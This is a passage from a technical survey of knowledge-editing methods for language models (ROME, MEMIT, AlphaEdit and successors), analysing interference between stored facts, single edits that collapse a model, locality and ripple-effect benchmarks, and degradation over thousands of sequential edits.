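An MLP consists of two weight matrices with a nonlinear function between them. Meng and colleagues treat the second matrix, W, as a key-value memory. The first matrix and the nonlinear function turn the state at the subject's last token into a key vector, k. W turns this key into a value, Wk, which later layers use.

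Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), replaces the value for one key. It first computes a key k₁ for the subject by averaging over 50 short random texts placed before the subject's name. It then searches by gradient descent for a value v₁ that makes the model give the new answer, while keeping its predictions for "[subject] is a" close to what they were. Finally, it changes W so that k₁ produces exactly v₁ and the outputs for all other stored keys change as little as possible in total squared error. The solution is

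Ŵ = W + r (C⁻¹k₁)ᵀ / (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁), with r = v₁ − Wk₁

The residual r is the difference between the new value and the old one. C is the key covariance, the sum of kkᵀ over the stored keys. Nobody has a list of the stored keys, so ROME estimates C from the keys that Wikipedia text produces.

### The side effect on another fact

Multiplying the update by some other key k′ gives the change in the layer's output for that key:

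change at k′ = p(k₁, k′) r, with p(k₁, k′) = (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k′) / (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁)

The edit also adds the same residual to every other fact, scaled by the overlap p between that fact's key and the edited key. The overlap is 1 for the edited key and can be negative for others.

This formula is exact for an edit of any size because the edit does not change earlier layers, so the keys stay the same, and the output for a fixed key is linear in W. The nonlinearity begins in the later layers that take this output as input. To first order, the edit changes another fact's score by p times g′·r, where g′ is the gradient of that score with respect to the edited layer's output. An overlap of 0.5 could therefore change one answer but not another.

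The matrix C strongly affects how much an edit changes other facts. Suppose a layer stores only two keys, (10, 1) and (10, −1), which have a cosine of 0.98. A gradient step on the first fact moves W along k₁ and would pass 98% of the change on to the second. ROME moves W along C⁻¹k₁ instead. Here C is diagonal with entries 200 and 2, so C⁻¹ shrinks the component that the keys share much more than the component in which they differ. As a result, k₁ᵀC⁻¹k′ = 100/200 − 1/2 = 0, and ROME edits the first fact without changing the second.

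This change to W stores v₁ with the smallest possible total squared change to this layer's outputs over the stored keys. But minimising a total protects common keys best, so a rare key close to k₁ can still have most of the residual added to its output.

### Editing many facts at once

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended ROME to batches of thousands of facts. Their method, MEMIT, stacks the new keys as columns of a matrix K₁ and the residuals as columns of R, and minimises the squared error on old and new facts together:

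Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, with C₀ = λ E[kkᵀ]

The weight on the old facts, λ, is typically 15,000. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes ROME and MEMIT as two versions of one objective. ROME requires the new value to be exact, whereas MEMIT only penalises the error.

For a single MEMIT edit at a single layer, the change at another key is r (k₁ᵀC₀⁻¹k′) / (1 + k₁ᵀC₀⁻¹k₁). This change and the intended one are both smaller than in ROME by the same factor, so the ratio of side effect to intended effect is still the overlap p. Unlike ROME's, MEMIT's denominator is never smaller than 1, which matters below.

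MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights). Editing one layer changes the keys in later layers, so MEMIT edits the layers in ascending order and recomputes the keys after each one. The overlap formula still holds within each layer, but it does not describe the whole edit.

### Why stored facts overlap

Editing would be lossless at the edited layer if p were zero for every pair of facts. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Knowledge in Superposition* that this requires the keys to be perpendicular after whitening, which replaces k with C^(−1/2)k so that the keys' covariance becomes the identity matrix. They computed p for all pairs among 128 facts in every layer of eleven models with up to 13 billion weights, and found pairs in every layer that were not perpendicular. They attribute this to superposition, in which a network uses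 nearly perpendicular directions to represent more things than it has dimensions, and conclude that lossless editing is impossible.

A short calculation supports them. If a layer stores n keys in d dimensions and h = k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁, the squared overlaps between k₁ and the other stored keys sum to 1/h − 1. The average of h over all the keys is d/n. If no key is a linear combination of the others, which requires n ≤ d, then h is 1 for every key and no keys overlap. With a million keys in 10,000 dimensions, h averages 0.01, so the squared overlaps for a typical key sum to about 99. This is a root-mean-square overlap of about 1% per key.

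So some interference is unavoidable, but it is typically small. The calculation also weakens Hu and colleagues' conclusion that models tend to store facts perpendicularly. Their evidence is that in Llama3-8B and Llama3.1-8B, the angles between whitened keys cluster around 90 degrees, while the angles between raw keys do not. But whitening makes almost any large set of keys nearly perpendicular on average, so much of this clustering would appear even without such a tendency.

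Models differ in the tail, the few pairs that overlap strongly. Hu and colleagues measured it with kurtosis, which is high when a distribution has a sharp peak and long tails. Kurtosis tended to rise with model size in the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 families and was lower in later layers. They took higher kurtosis to mean less overlap, but it is poor evidence for that because doubling every overlap would leave it unchanged. Their lists of the most strongly overlapping pairs are more informative. In the first layer, the twentieth-largest overlap was 0.61 in GPT-2 Small, 0.53 in GPT-2 Medium, 0.35 in GPT-2 Large and 0.07 in GPT-J. Fewer pairs seem to overlap strongly in larger models.

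The highest overlap on the GPT-J list is 1.00, shared by pairs such as the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky, or Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1. These overlaps can be explained by how the subjects end. GPT-J runs attention and the MLP in parallel, so the key in its first layer depends only on the subject's last token, and all the pairs with an overlap of 1.00 have subjects that are the same or end in the same letters or digits. The next pair on the list, at 0.13, is Windows 2000 and the Honda S2000. Hu and colleagues suggest instead that the model binds closely related knowledge together. MEMIT does not edit this layer in GPT-J, and later layers have more context to distinguish the two Vladimirs, so these extreme cases are weak evidence about practical edits.

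### Single edits that wreck a model

Editing a single fact can severely damage a model for a few facts, even though the small typical overlap suggests that one edit should do little harm. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) was the first to describe "disabling edits", single ROME edits that destroy a model's general abilities. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, then searched for them systematically. They took the 21,919 false statements in CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues had built to test ROME, and edited each one into a fresh copy of the model. After each edit they measured perplexity on 50 ordinary sentences and counted anything above 1,000 as a collapse. The table shows the number of collapses and the worst edit's effect on perplexity and on PIQA, a test of physical common sense on which guessing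 scores 50%.

| Model | Edits causing collapse | Perplexity before | Perplexity after worst edit | PIQA before | PIQA after worst edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77 | 68.4 | 179,838 | 70.8% | 52.7% |
| GPT-J | 85 | 50.3 | 184,391 | 75.4% | 51.9% |
| Llama2-7B | 21 | 37.3 | 7,751 | 78.5% | 50.9% |

At most 0.4% of the edits caused a collapse, which helps explain why the problem did not show up in average scores. Together, the collapses involve 107 different facts, which Yang and colleagues collected in a set called HardCF. The facts that cause collapse in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J are mostly the same, and their subject is usually a single common word at the start of the prompt, as in "Canada is a part of the NATO", where the edit replaces "NATO" with "FIFA". For Llama2-7B, the subjects usually end in a full stop, like "Call Cobbs, Jr."

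Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, traced the collapses to the published code. The formula uses one key throughout, the average over random prefixes. The code used this average, k₁, in some places and the key of the plain prompt, k°, in others:

Δ = (v₁ − Wk°) (C⁻¹k₁)ᵀ / (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k°)

Because of this difference, the edit adds the residual times (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k′) / (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k°) at any key k′. The fraction equals 1 on the plain prompt, so the edit still works there. For other keys it can be very large, because the denominator can be close to zero even though k₁ and k° usually resemble each other.

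A follow-up paper, *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), measured the denominator. For GPT-2 XL, it averaged 9.60 in normal edits and 0.04 in edits that caused a collapse, and for GPT-J, 12.78 and 0.04. A denominator 240 times smaller turns an overlap of 1% into 240%, so an unrelated fact receives more than twice the full residual.

They also explain why the failures involved short subjects at the start of a prompt. The first token in a text cannot draw on any other token, and in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J its key looks very different from the keys of later tokens. If the subject is the first token, k° is such an outlier, but k₁ is not, because the random prefixes push the subject to a later position. Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B avoid the problem because they put a special token at the start of every text, but they also collapse if that token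 is removed.

Using the averaged key everywhere prevented the collapses. In this study's runs, the highest perplexity among the hard cases fell from 26,085 to 70.7 for GPT-2 XL, and from 25,909 to 51.8 for GPT-J. At first, only 5% of the repaired edits took effect in GPT-2 XL and 31% in GPT-J, because the test prompts still began with the subject and so produced the outlying key. When Yang and colleagues put a random prefix before the test prompts, success rose to 100% in both models. The repair also worked for the 21 facts whose edits had broken Llama2-7B, but nobody has explained the role of the final full stop in those cases.

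These collapses are weaker evidence against linear reasoning than they first appear. The side effects at the edited layer were exactly linear, and applying the overlap calculation to the update implemented in the code would have predicted them. The mistake was to assume that an edit to one fact must be small. Gupta and colleagues found that the disabling updates were orders of magnitude larger than those of their corrected version, so checking the size of each update would have caught them.

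The bug explains only some of what goes wrong with these facts. MEMIT's denominator cannot vanish, and *Model Editing at Scale* found it more robust to single destabilising edits. Yet when Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to apply all 107 HardCF edits one after another to Llama2-7B, perplexity rose to about 68,500, compared with about 100 after 107 normal edits. Gupta and colleagues also report that models still degrade under long series of corrected ROME edits. Null-space projection, the subject of the next section, is meant to solve this problem.

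### What the locality test checks

CounterFact's version of the locality test uses neighbours, which are other subjects for which the old answer is true. If the edit changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, the model is tested on the native language of Montesquieu and passes if it gives "French" a higher probability than "English". Meng and colleagues report that GPT-J passed 83.0% of these tests before editing and 78.9% after a ROME edit, while 99.9% of the edits succeeded. Ordinary fine-tuning changed the fact just as often, but the model then passed only 10.3% of the neighbour tests. After MEMIT wrote 10,000 facts into GPT-J in one batch, the model passed 73.7%.

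Another version uses unrelated questions drawn at random. On zsRE, a question-answering set, GPT-2 XL scored 24.2% both before and after ROME edits, and it still scored 23.2% after fine-tuning, even though fine-tuning damages neighbours. Meng and colleagues warn that this score is not sensitive to damage, because random facts are seldom at risk. In the overlap formula, a randomly chosen key nearly always has a small p.

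*KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) scores locality as the first section defined it, by whether the edited model answers as before. This measure does register severe damage. ROME scores 1% on CounterFact after 3,000 edits to Llama3-8B-Instruct.

Locality scores can fail to detect a collapse caused by a single edit. Yang and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to change the maker of the product Motion from Apple to Microsoft. Perplexity rose to 6,275 and PIQA accuracy fell to 54.6%, but the locality score was 1, the maximum. Another edit, which changed the headquarters of Vanderbilt University to Toronto, scored 0 on locality but left perplexity unchanged. Locality after one edit is measured on a few short completions, so it is a poor test of whether the model can still write a sentence.

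*Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) reports a failure that can occur without collapse. Its test, CounterFact+, places the edited statement before each neighbour prompt, so that one prompt becomes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The table shows the percentage of neighbour tests passed. FT-L fine-tunes a single layer and limits how far each weight can move.

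| | GPT-2 XL, CounterFact | GPT-2 XL, CounterFact+ | GPT-J, CounterFact | GPT-J, CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 78 | 52 | 83 | 63 |
| FT-L | 71 | 38 | 79 | 54 |
| ROME | 76 | 14 | 79 | 33 |
| MEMIT | 77 | 32 | 82 | 40 |

The unedited models also do worse on CounterFact+, since a sentence ending in "English" makes a model more likely to answer "English" next. This accounts for 20 of the 46 points that ROME loses in GPT-J. The other 26 are a side effect that the original test did not show. ROME and MEMIT look at least as good as FT-L on the original test but clearly worse on CounterFact+.

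Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues found the same pattern with a second measure, the KL divergence between the next-token predictions of the edited and unedited GPT-J, which also picks up changes to words other than the old and new answers. The divergence on the new prompts was about 5 times that on the old ones for ROME and 11 times for MEMIT, but only 1.6 times for FT-L. In one of their examples, a smaller model edited to place the Louvre in Rome completes "Obama was born in" with "Rome" when the prompt also mentions the Louvre. They call such edits "loud facts".

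The overlap formula suggests why neighbour prompts were the wrong place to look for interference in the original test. They contain other subjects, whose keys overlap little with the edited subject's key. Once a prompt mentions the edited subject, it contains a key with an overlap near 1, and the layer writes almost the full residual at that token, as intended. Attention in later layers can then carry that residual to a question about somebody else. The formula doesn't cover this step because it happens after the edited layer. A tangent model of the whole network might still predict it if its Jacobian were computed on prompts of this kind, but the study did not test this.

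### Ripple effects

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* presents RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests whether editing one fact also updates the facts that follow from it. For example, if an edit makes Leonardo DiCaprio a Syrian citizen, the model's answer about which language he speaks should also change. Prominent editing methods often failed these tests, and stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, did best.

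The benchmark has six kinds of question, four about things that should change after an edit and two about things that should stay the same. According to *RIPPLECOT* (2024), models do worst on the two kinds that chain two facts together, and performance tends to fall further as the number of steps grows. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* reports a success rate of over 90% for direct edits but no more than about 50% for ripple effects, even on the easiest kind of question.

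The key a question uses explains many of these failures. The key is computed at the last token of the subject, and a language model reads from left to right, so words after the subject cannot affect it. "Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of", "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" and "Leonardo DiCaprio speaks" all produce the same key, and the edited layer adds the same residual to each. The later layers must then use this residual differently for each question, and ROME's only safeguard is the term for "[subject] is a". A statement that begins with Syria uses a different key and may receive almost none of this residual. Meng and colleagues note that ROME's edits work in only one direction, so a fact and its reverse need separate edits.

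*Messy Ripple Effects* reports the errors we would expect from this. GPT-2 XL and Llama2-7B still completed the negated sentence with "Syria". The likelihood gains for the plain and negated statements rose together almost linearly, and the two statements had very similar gradients. The models also tended to answer "Syria" when asked about DiCaprio's language. For that question, the gradient of the edited fact was much closer to the gradient for "Syria" than to the gradient for the correct answer, "Arabic". Edits to Baichuan, a bilingual model, mostly failed to carry over between English and Chinese, and the cosine similarity between gradients in the two languages was close to zero.

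These results, along with the strong correlations reported in the first section, are good evidence that a linear account captures much of how an edit spreads, but weaker evidence about interference. On the two kinds of question whose answers should stay the same, the paper reports no significant correlation between the gradient cosine and the change in the answer's log-probability. It presents this as confirmation that the cosine is specific to wanted ripple effects, but it is also a negative result for predicting damage.

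Part of the problem may be that the cosine uses the raw overlap between keys, which ROME largely removes by whitening, and ignores the size and direction of the residual. If each fact's score depends on the edited matrix W only through the subject's last token, the inner product of two facts' gradients with respect to W is (g₁·g′)(k₁·k′), where g₁ and g′ are the gradients of their scores with respect to the layer's output. The first-order effect of a ROME edit on the second fact is instead (g′·r) p(k₁, k′). A fairer test of the linear account would take the inner product of the second fact's gradient and the actual update.

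*Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) argues that unwanted effects follow correlations in the model's internal representations, which can differ from the links people see between facts. The newest evidence, from *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026), fits this view. The paper compared five editing methods and grouped edits by how close the edited key is to the keys of related facts. Unwanted changes were more frequent when the keys of facts that should stay the same were closer to the edited key, as the overlap formula would predict. They were also more frequent where such facts were densely packed.

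Moderately close keys went with better propagation of wanted changes, but propagation could be worse with very close keys when the related facts needed different new answers. One would expect this if every nearby key receives a scaled copy of a single residual. A measure of how much two facts move together in the weights, which is conceptually closer to the gradient cosine, was associated with wanted changes under most methods and more weakly with unwanted ones. The study compares naturally occurring facts without manipulating the keys, so it cannot show that proximity causes the interference.

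## Protecting old knowledge with a null space over thousands of edits

ROME and MEMIT keep the total disturbance to stored facts low, while AlphaEdit (Fang et al., 2025) is designed to eliminate it. AlphaEdit changes the weights only along directions in which the stored keys have no component, so the edited layer should return exactly the old value for every stored key. No other editing method has as clear an argument for isolation, and the argument doesn't depend on the edit being small.

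### The guarantee and its proof

Let the columns of K₀ be the keys to keep and the columns of V₀ their values, so that WK₀ = V₀ before any edit. According to Lyu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *EvoEdit*, editors typically estimate K₀ from about 100,000 facts drawn from Wikipedia. AlphaEdit computes the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ, collects those with an eigenvalue of zero in a matrix U₀, and forms the projector

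P = U₀U₀ᵀ

Multiplying a key by P keeps only the part perpendicular to every stored key. Stored keys have no such part, so PK₀ = 0.

The method then looks for an update of the form ΔP that gives the new keys K₁ their new values V₁. Two penalties discourage it from disturbing the keys Kₚ of earlier edits and from growing large:

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖² + λ‖ΔP‖²

The minimum has a closed form. With R = V₁ − WK₁ for the residuals and A = KₚKₚᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ, it is

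ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(AP + λI)⁻¹

Since P² = P, the products P(AP + λI) and (PA + λI)P are equal, which allows P to move to the right-hand end. The proof then takes two lines:

ΔP = RK₁ᵀ(PA + λI)⁻¹P

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ + RK₁ᵀ(PA + λI)⁻¹PK₀ = V₀

This holds for any number of updates of any size. If the edited layer gives the same output as before at every token of a text, the later layers receive the same input, so the model's answer cannot change, however nonlinear those layers are.

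The proof needs each update to end in P, and seemingly harmless processing can break this. *FedAlphaEdit* (Sugawara and Okada, 2026) covers the case where institutions edit copies of one model separately and then merge the updates. The existing merging rule multiplies each update on the right by a matrix of weights, so the result no longer ends in P. With 5,000 edits to GPT-2 XL split among ten parties, about 14% of the merged update, measured by its norm, fell outside the null space. Specificity, the score on CounterFact's neighbour prompts, dropped from 64.4% to 60.2%, and edit success dropped from 97.1% to 79.7%. Plain averaging would have kept the guarantee, because multiplying an update by a single number leaves P at the end.

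### An empty null space

The more basic problem is that an exact null space rarely exists. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) points out that K₀K₀ᵀ has full rank in practice. None of its eigenvalues is zero, so no direction is perpendicular to all the stored keys. AlphaEdit therefore treats every eigenvalue below a threshold, typically 0.02, as zero, which makes PK₀ small but not zero.

The projection P can fail to protect an old fact, as the two-key layer from the previous section shows. Its keys were (10, 1) and (10, −1), and K₀K₀ᵀ had the eigenvalues 200 and 2. If the threshold lies between them, P removes the first direction and keeps the second. An edit to the first fact can then change W only along the second direction, where the keys are 1 and −1, so whatever it adds to the first value it subtracts from the second. ROME, which divides by the eigenvalues and has no cutoff, did not change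 the second fact. A threshold of 0.02 is far stricter than the one in this example, but a direction with a small eigenvalue can still be the one that distinguishes two facts.

What remains of the guarantee is a bound. If P keeps only directions with eigenvalues below 0.02, then

‖ΔPK₀‖ ≤ √0.02 ‖ΔP‖ ≈ 0.14 ‖ΔP‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The total disturbance to the stored values is at most about a seventh of the size of the update. That is useful as long as the accumulated update stays small, which the projector itself does nothing to ensure.

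Liu and colleagues call the left-hand side "knowledge leakage". They tracked it over 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama3-8B, running AlphaEdit with and without the penalty that protects earlier edits. Leakage grew in both versions and often exceeded MEMIT's. AlphaEdit can leak more than MEMIT because MEMIT explicitly penalises changes to the outputs for K₀. AlphaEdit dropped that penalty, which would have been redundant if PK₀ had been zero.

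### From 2,000 edits to 10,000

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reran the published code and largely confirmed the original scores. After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama3-8B, applied in batches of 100, 99.3% of the edits had taken effect, against 98.9% in the original paper. Specificity, which measures how well facts close to the edited ones are preserved, fell from 89.5% to 69.0%. The original paper reported a similar drop, to 67.9%. GPT-2 XL lost 12 points and GPT-J lost 8. On the less sensitive zsRE test, Llama3-8B's specificity barely changed, from 31.9% to 32.9%.

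The edited models wrote incoherent text even though their probability scores matched the original paper's. Suresh and Hariharan found a likely error in the code that generates text. Working around it improved the unedited models' text, but the edited models' text stayed incoherent. They could not establish whether the editing or the rest of the code caused this.

The original evaluation stopped at 3,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan extended it to 10,000 and added three tests: BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions), HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) and XSTest, which mixes requests a model should refuse with harmless ones that sound dangerous. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for Llama3-8B. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam.

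| Edits | MMLU | BoolQ | HellaSwag | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| 3,000 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| 5,000 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| 6,000 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.33 |

Most of the scores hold up fairly well up to 3,000 edits, but BoolQ and XSTest collapse between 5,000 and 6,000. If the F1 score averages over both classes, a model that treated every request alike would get the same XSTest score of 0.33 on a balanced set. So the edited model had probably stopped telling safe from unsafe requests, though we can't tell from the score whether it refused everything or nothing. All the edits concerned facts, and none targeted refusals.

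The CounterFact scores at 5,000 edits are harder to trust. Efficacy, the share of edits that take effect, was close to 50% in all four models tested, which is chance for a comparison between two answers. At 10,000 edits it was 97.8% in GPT-J and 69.4% in Llama3-8B. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether GPT-J's recovery is an artifact. A fault in the 5,000-edit run seems at least as likely as a real recovery, especially since Llama3-8B still had its full XSTest score at that point. The 10,000-edit figures for Llama3-8B look more reliable because Lyu and colleagues got similar results for AlphaEdit on the same model. They measured 66.8% efficacy and 51.8% specificity, while Suresh and Hariharan measured 69.4% and 52.9%.

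Smaller models can fail much earlier. Llama3.2-3B's MMLU score fell from 0.54 to 0.16 within the first 1,000 edits, yet after 2,000 edits, 97.5% of them still registered as successful and the model's specificity was 66.5%. From the editing scores alone, it would have seemed about as healthy as Llama3-8B.

Results on other model families were uneven. Qwen2.5-3B did better than any of the original models, with 99.8% efficacy and a loss of only 4 points of specificity after 2,000 edits. On Phi-3 and Gemma-2, efficacy stayed below 50%. Phi-3 was a poor test case because, even before editing, it gave "Berlin" a slightly higher probability than "Paris" as the capital of France. For Gemma-2, Suresh and Hariharan suspect a normalization step that rescales the MLP's output nonlinearly, which they suggest undermines the preservation guarantee. This step may well explain why many edits fail. But it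 returns the same output whenever it receives the same input, so it cannot undermine an exact guarantee and could only magnify an existing leak.

### Projection or regularization

*FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of AlphaEdit's relative success comes from the projector, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Keys in this model have 14,336 dimensions, but only a few dozen directions had eigenvalues above the default threshold. The projector was therefore almost the identity matrix and left updates nearly unchanged. Switching it off and keeping everything else the same barely changed the curves for efficacy, generalization to reworded prompts and specificity over most of the range of λ.

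Varying λ, the penalty on the size of the update, made a far bigger difference. At λ = 10⁻⁵, the updates grew by many orders of magnitude as editing went on, and performance collapsed. At 10⁻⁴, they had large temporary spikes, and at 10⁻³ and above they stayed bounded. Raising λ from 10⁻³ to 1 changed the average of the three scores by less than a point on Llama and by at most about 1.6 points on Qwen2.5-7B. The exact value of λ seems to matter little once it is large enough to keep the updates bounded.

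This kind of runaway can happen even in a linear system, if each correction makes the next one larger. AlphaEdit computes each residual from the current weights, so if earlier edits have disturbed the value at the next key, the next edit has to correct that disturbance as well as write the new fact. Suppose every edit leaks 1% of its residual onto each later key, always in the direction that makes the later residual longer. The residuals then grow by 1% per edit and are about 21,000 times their original size after 1,000 edits. This is a worst case, since real leaks would partly cancel.

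Yang and colleagues tried a stronger projector by lowering the threshold so that P removed more directions. Specificity rose, but efficacy and generalization dropped sharply. Old and new facts depend on the same directions, which fits the earlier calculation that a layer with many more keys than dimensions cannot keep all the keys separate.

Both versions of AlphaEdit in the ablation kept the penalty on disturbing earlier edits, so the test isolates the projector's effect but does not show that λ alone protects old knowledge. The test also covers only about 1,000 edits. Within that range, it is strong evidence that the projector, the component with the proof, contributes little.

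FisherEdit, which Yang and colleagues propose instead, drops the projector and penalizes changes to sensitive weights more heavily. Its penalty is λ Σ Fᵢⱼ Δᵢⱼ², where Fᵢⱼ is an estimate of the Fisher matrix's diagonal entry for one weight. This is a simplified form of the second-order estimate ½ΔᵀFΔ from the first section. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, FisherEdit reached a specificity of 75.7%, compared with 73.3% for AlphaEdit at its default setting. With all the Fᵢⱼ set equal, specificity was 72.2%, so knowing which weights are sensitive helped by only 3.5 points.

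### How small shifts add up

As in the first section's example of 1,000 edits, the effect of small leaks depends on whether they share a direction. Suppose each edit shifts an output that should stay fixed by 5% of a typical residual. If the shifts point in random directions, 1,000 of them add up to about 1.6 residuals (0.05 × √1000), somewhat more than a deliberate edit would move the output. If they all point the same way, they add up to 50 residuals, and almost nothing of the original value can remain.

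Real edits fall between these extremes, and a slight alignment is enough to matter. If the shifts have an average cosine of c with one another, the squared length of the sum of n shifts of size ε is

ε²(n + n(n − 1)c)

With c = 0.01, the 1,000 shifts add up to 5.2 residuals instead of 1.6. At 10,000 edits the total is about 50, ten times the random case. Any two edits with a cosine of 0.01 would look almost perfectly independent, but the second term exceeds the first once n is larger than about 1/c.

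Liu and colleagues use the same kind of expansion to explain why protecting earlier edits also unintentionally protects the rest of the model. The squared size of the total weight change is the sum of the squared sizes of the edits plus twice the sum of the inner products between all pairs. In MEMIT, adding the keys of past edits to the matrix that the formula inverts penalizes further changes along those keys. This reduces the inner products between new and old updates, so the total change stays smaller. Their proof assumes that no two updates have a negative inner product, so it doesn't cover edits that cancel each other.

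Their experiments support the explanation. Making each update smaller by other means, such as doubling MEMIT's penalty on old facts or replacing the past keys with random ones, slowed the growth of the total change but reduced editing performance more. Stronger evidence comes from edits that are bound to overlap. Edits anchored at the last word of a prompt have similar keys because that word is often a common one like "is". On Llama3-8B, with past edits protected, efficacy after 300 edits was 96.8% for edits anchored at the subject and 54.7% for edits anchored at the last word. After 2,000 edits, the figures were 95.6% and zero. Without protection, the subject-anchored edits had also collapsed by 2,000 edits.

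BetaEdit, the paper's own method, makes two changes to AlphaEdit. It restores the penalty on changing the outputs for K₀, and every 1,000 edits it recomputes the projector to cover the edits made so far. The table shows results on CounterFact for Llama3-8B. All three methods make one edit at a time and protect past edits. The scores are lower than those above because an answer counts as correct only if it is the model's top choice. By this measure, specificity is 22% even before editing.

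| Method | Efficacy, 5,000 edits | Specificity, 5,000 edits | Efficacy, 10,000 edits | Specificity, 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 87.1 | 14.4 | 0 | 0 |
| AlphaEdit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BetaEdit | 89.0 | 15.1 | 73.2 | 10.2 |

MEMIT, which has no projector, outlasted AlphaEdit here. The order was reversed on GPT-J, where AlphaEdit still had an efficacy of 82.6% after 10,000 edits and MEMIT had 27.2%. The value of the projector therefore seems to depend on the model. BetaEdit kept Llama3-8B's MMLU score at 57.4% after 10,000 edits, close to its score of about 60% after a few hundred. Removing either of BetaEdit's two changes brought efficacy on Llama3-8B to zero by 5,000 edits. Even with both changes, BetaEdit did not restore isolation, since specificity still fell by more than half.

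In EvoEdit, Lyu and colleagues update the projector after every batch of edits, removing the directions that the new keys occupy. This mainly protects the edits from one another. After 2,000 edits to Llama3-8B, accuracy on the first 100 edited facts had dropped by 53% under AlphaEdit and by 2% under EvoEdit. At 10,000 edits, EvoEdit's specificity on CounterFact was 63.9%, 12 points above AlphaEdit's but still well below the unedited model's. This approach can also run out of room, because each new key can use up one of the 14,336 available dimensions. Fully protecting 10,000 edits could occupy more than two-thirds of them. EvoEdit saves room by ignoring the weaker directions, which allows a small amount of interference again. Lyu and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting error in the projector.

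### Do the directions themselves move?

So far the directions that matter have stayed fixed while shifts pile up along them. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, analyse this case and then ask whether it is realistic. They take a layer's activations on n inputs and find their principal directions, the perpendicular axes along which the activations vary most, then next most, and so on. If σ is the singular value for one direction, the unedited activations typically have size σ/√n along it. An edit that shifts them by c causes a relative distortion of

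R = √n |c| / σ

If T edits all push in the same direction and the principal directions stay fixed, the distortion is T times that of a single edit. This is the common-direction case described above, measured on a different scale.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest singular values are around 10⁻⁵ or below in most of the layers examined, so dividing by them makes nearly any shift look enormous. Ren and colleagues say they do not assume that these weak directions carry meaning. In their sequential tests, larger distortion went with worse reliability and locality for ROME and MEMIT, but this would also happen if distortion simply rose and performance fell as the number of edits grew. For AlphaEdit, they found no significant relationship between distortion and any of four performance measures, so this kind of distortion does not explain AlphaEdit's decline.

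Ren and colleagues also report that the principal directions drift. In layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B under AlphaEdit, the alignment between the original and edited top 100 directions was 0.97 after 200 edits, 0.81 after 500 and 0.55 after 1,000, where 1 means no change. The top 10 were still at 0.97 after 1,000 edits. For the top 2,000, the score jumped between 0.003 and 0.94 within the first two edits, which looks like noise. The paper describes the measure as the smallest angle between the two sets of directions. But two 2,000-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space almost always share a nearly common direction, so the smallest angle would give a score near 1. The scores near zero suggest that the measure is actually the largest angle. If so, a single direction dropping out of the top 2,000 could bring the score close to zero, and 0.55 for the top 100 means that the worst-aligned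 direction has turned a long way, while most of the others may have moved much less.

Even a large drift in the principal directions would not show that the tangent model fails. These directions summarise the activations and rotate whenever the activations shift unevenly, which can happen even when every activation changes in exact proportion to the change in the weights. Drift does invalidate a forecast that adds up distortions along the old directions. Showing that the model is nonlinear would require measuring how the Jacobian changes.

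FisherEdit comes closer to doing so. After 1,000 FisherEdit edits, Yang and colleagues re-estimated how sensitive the model's predictions were to each weight in the edited matrices. The new ranking of weights correlated with the old one at 0.86 to 0.90, and nearly three-quarters of the weights in the top tenth were still there. Updating the estimates during editing did not improve the results. If the Jacobian had changed almost completely, the old estimates should have become useless. However, the test covers only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix and stops well before the point where AlphaEdit breaks down.

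### How much of the failure is nonlinear

Most of AlphaEdit's failure appears to start with errors that linear analysis can detect. At the first edited layer, both the leak from a single edit and the sum of the leaks are exactly linear in the weights, so multiplying the planned update by K₀ would reveal them. The best evidence for this explanation is that targeting these linear quantities works. BetaEdit penalises the leak and the overlap with past edits but doesn't correct for curvature, and it keeps Llama3-8B functioning at 10,000 edits in a setting where AlphaEdit fails by 5,000.

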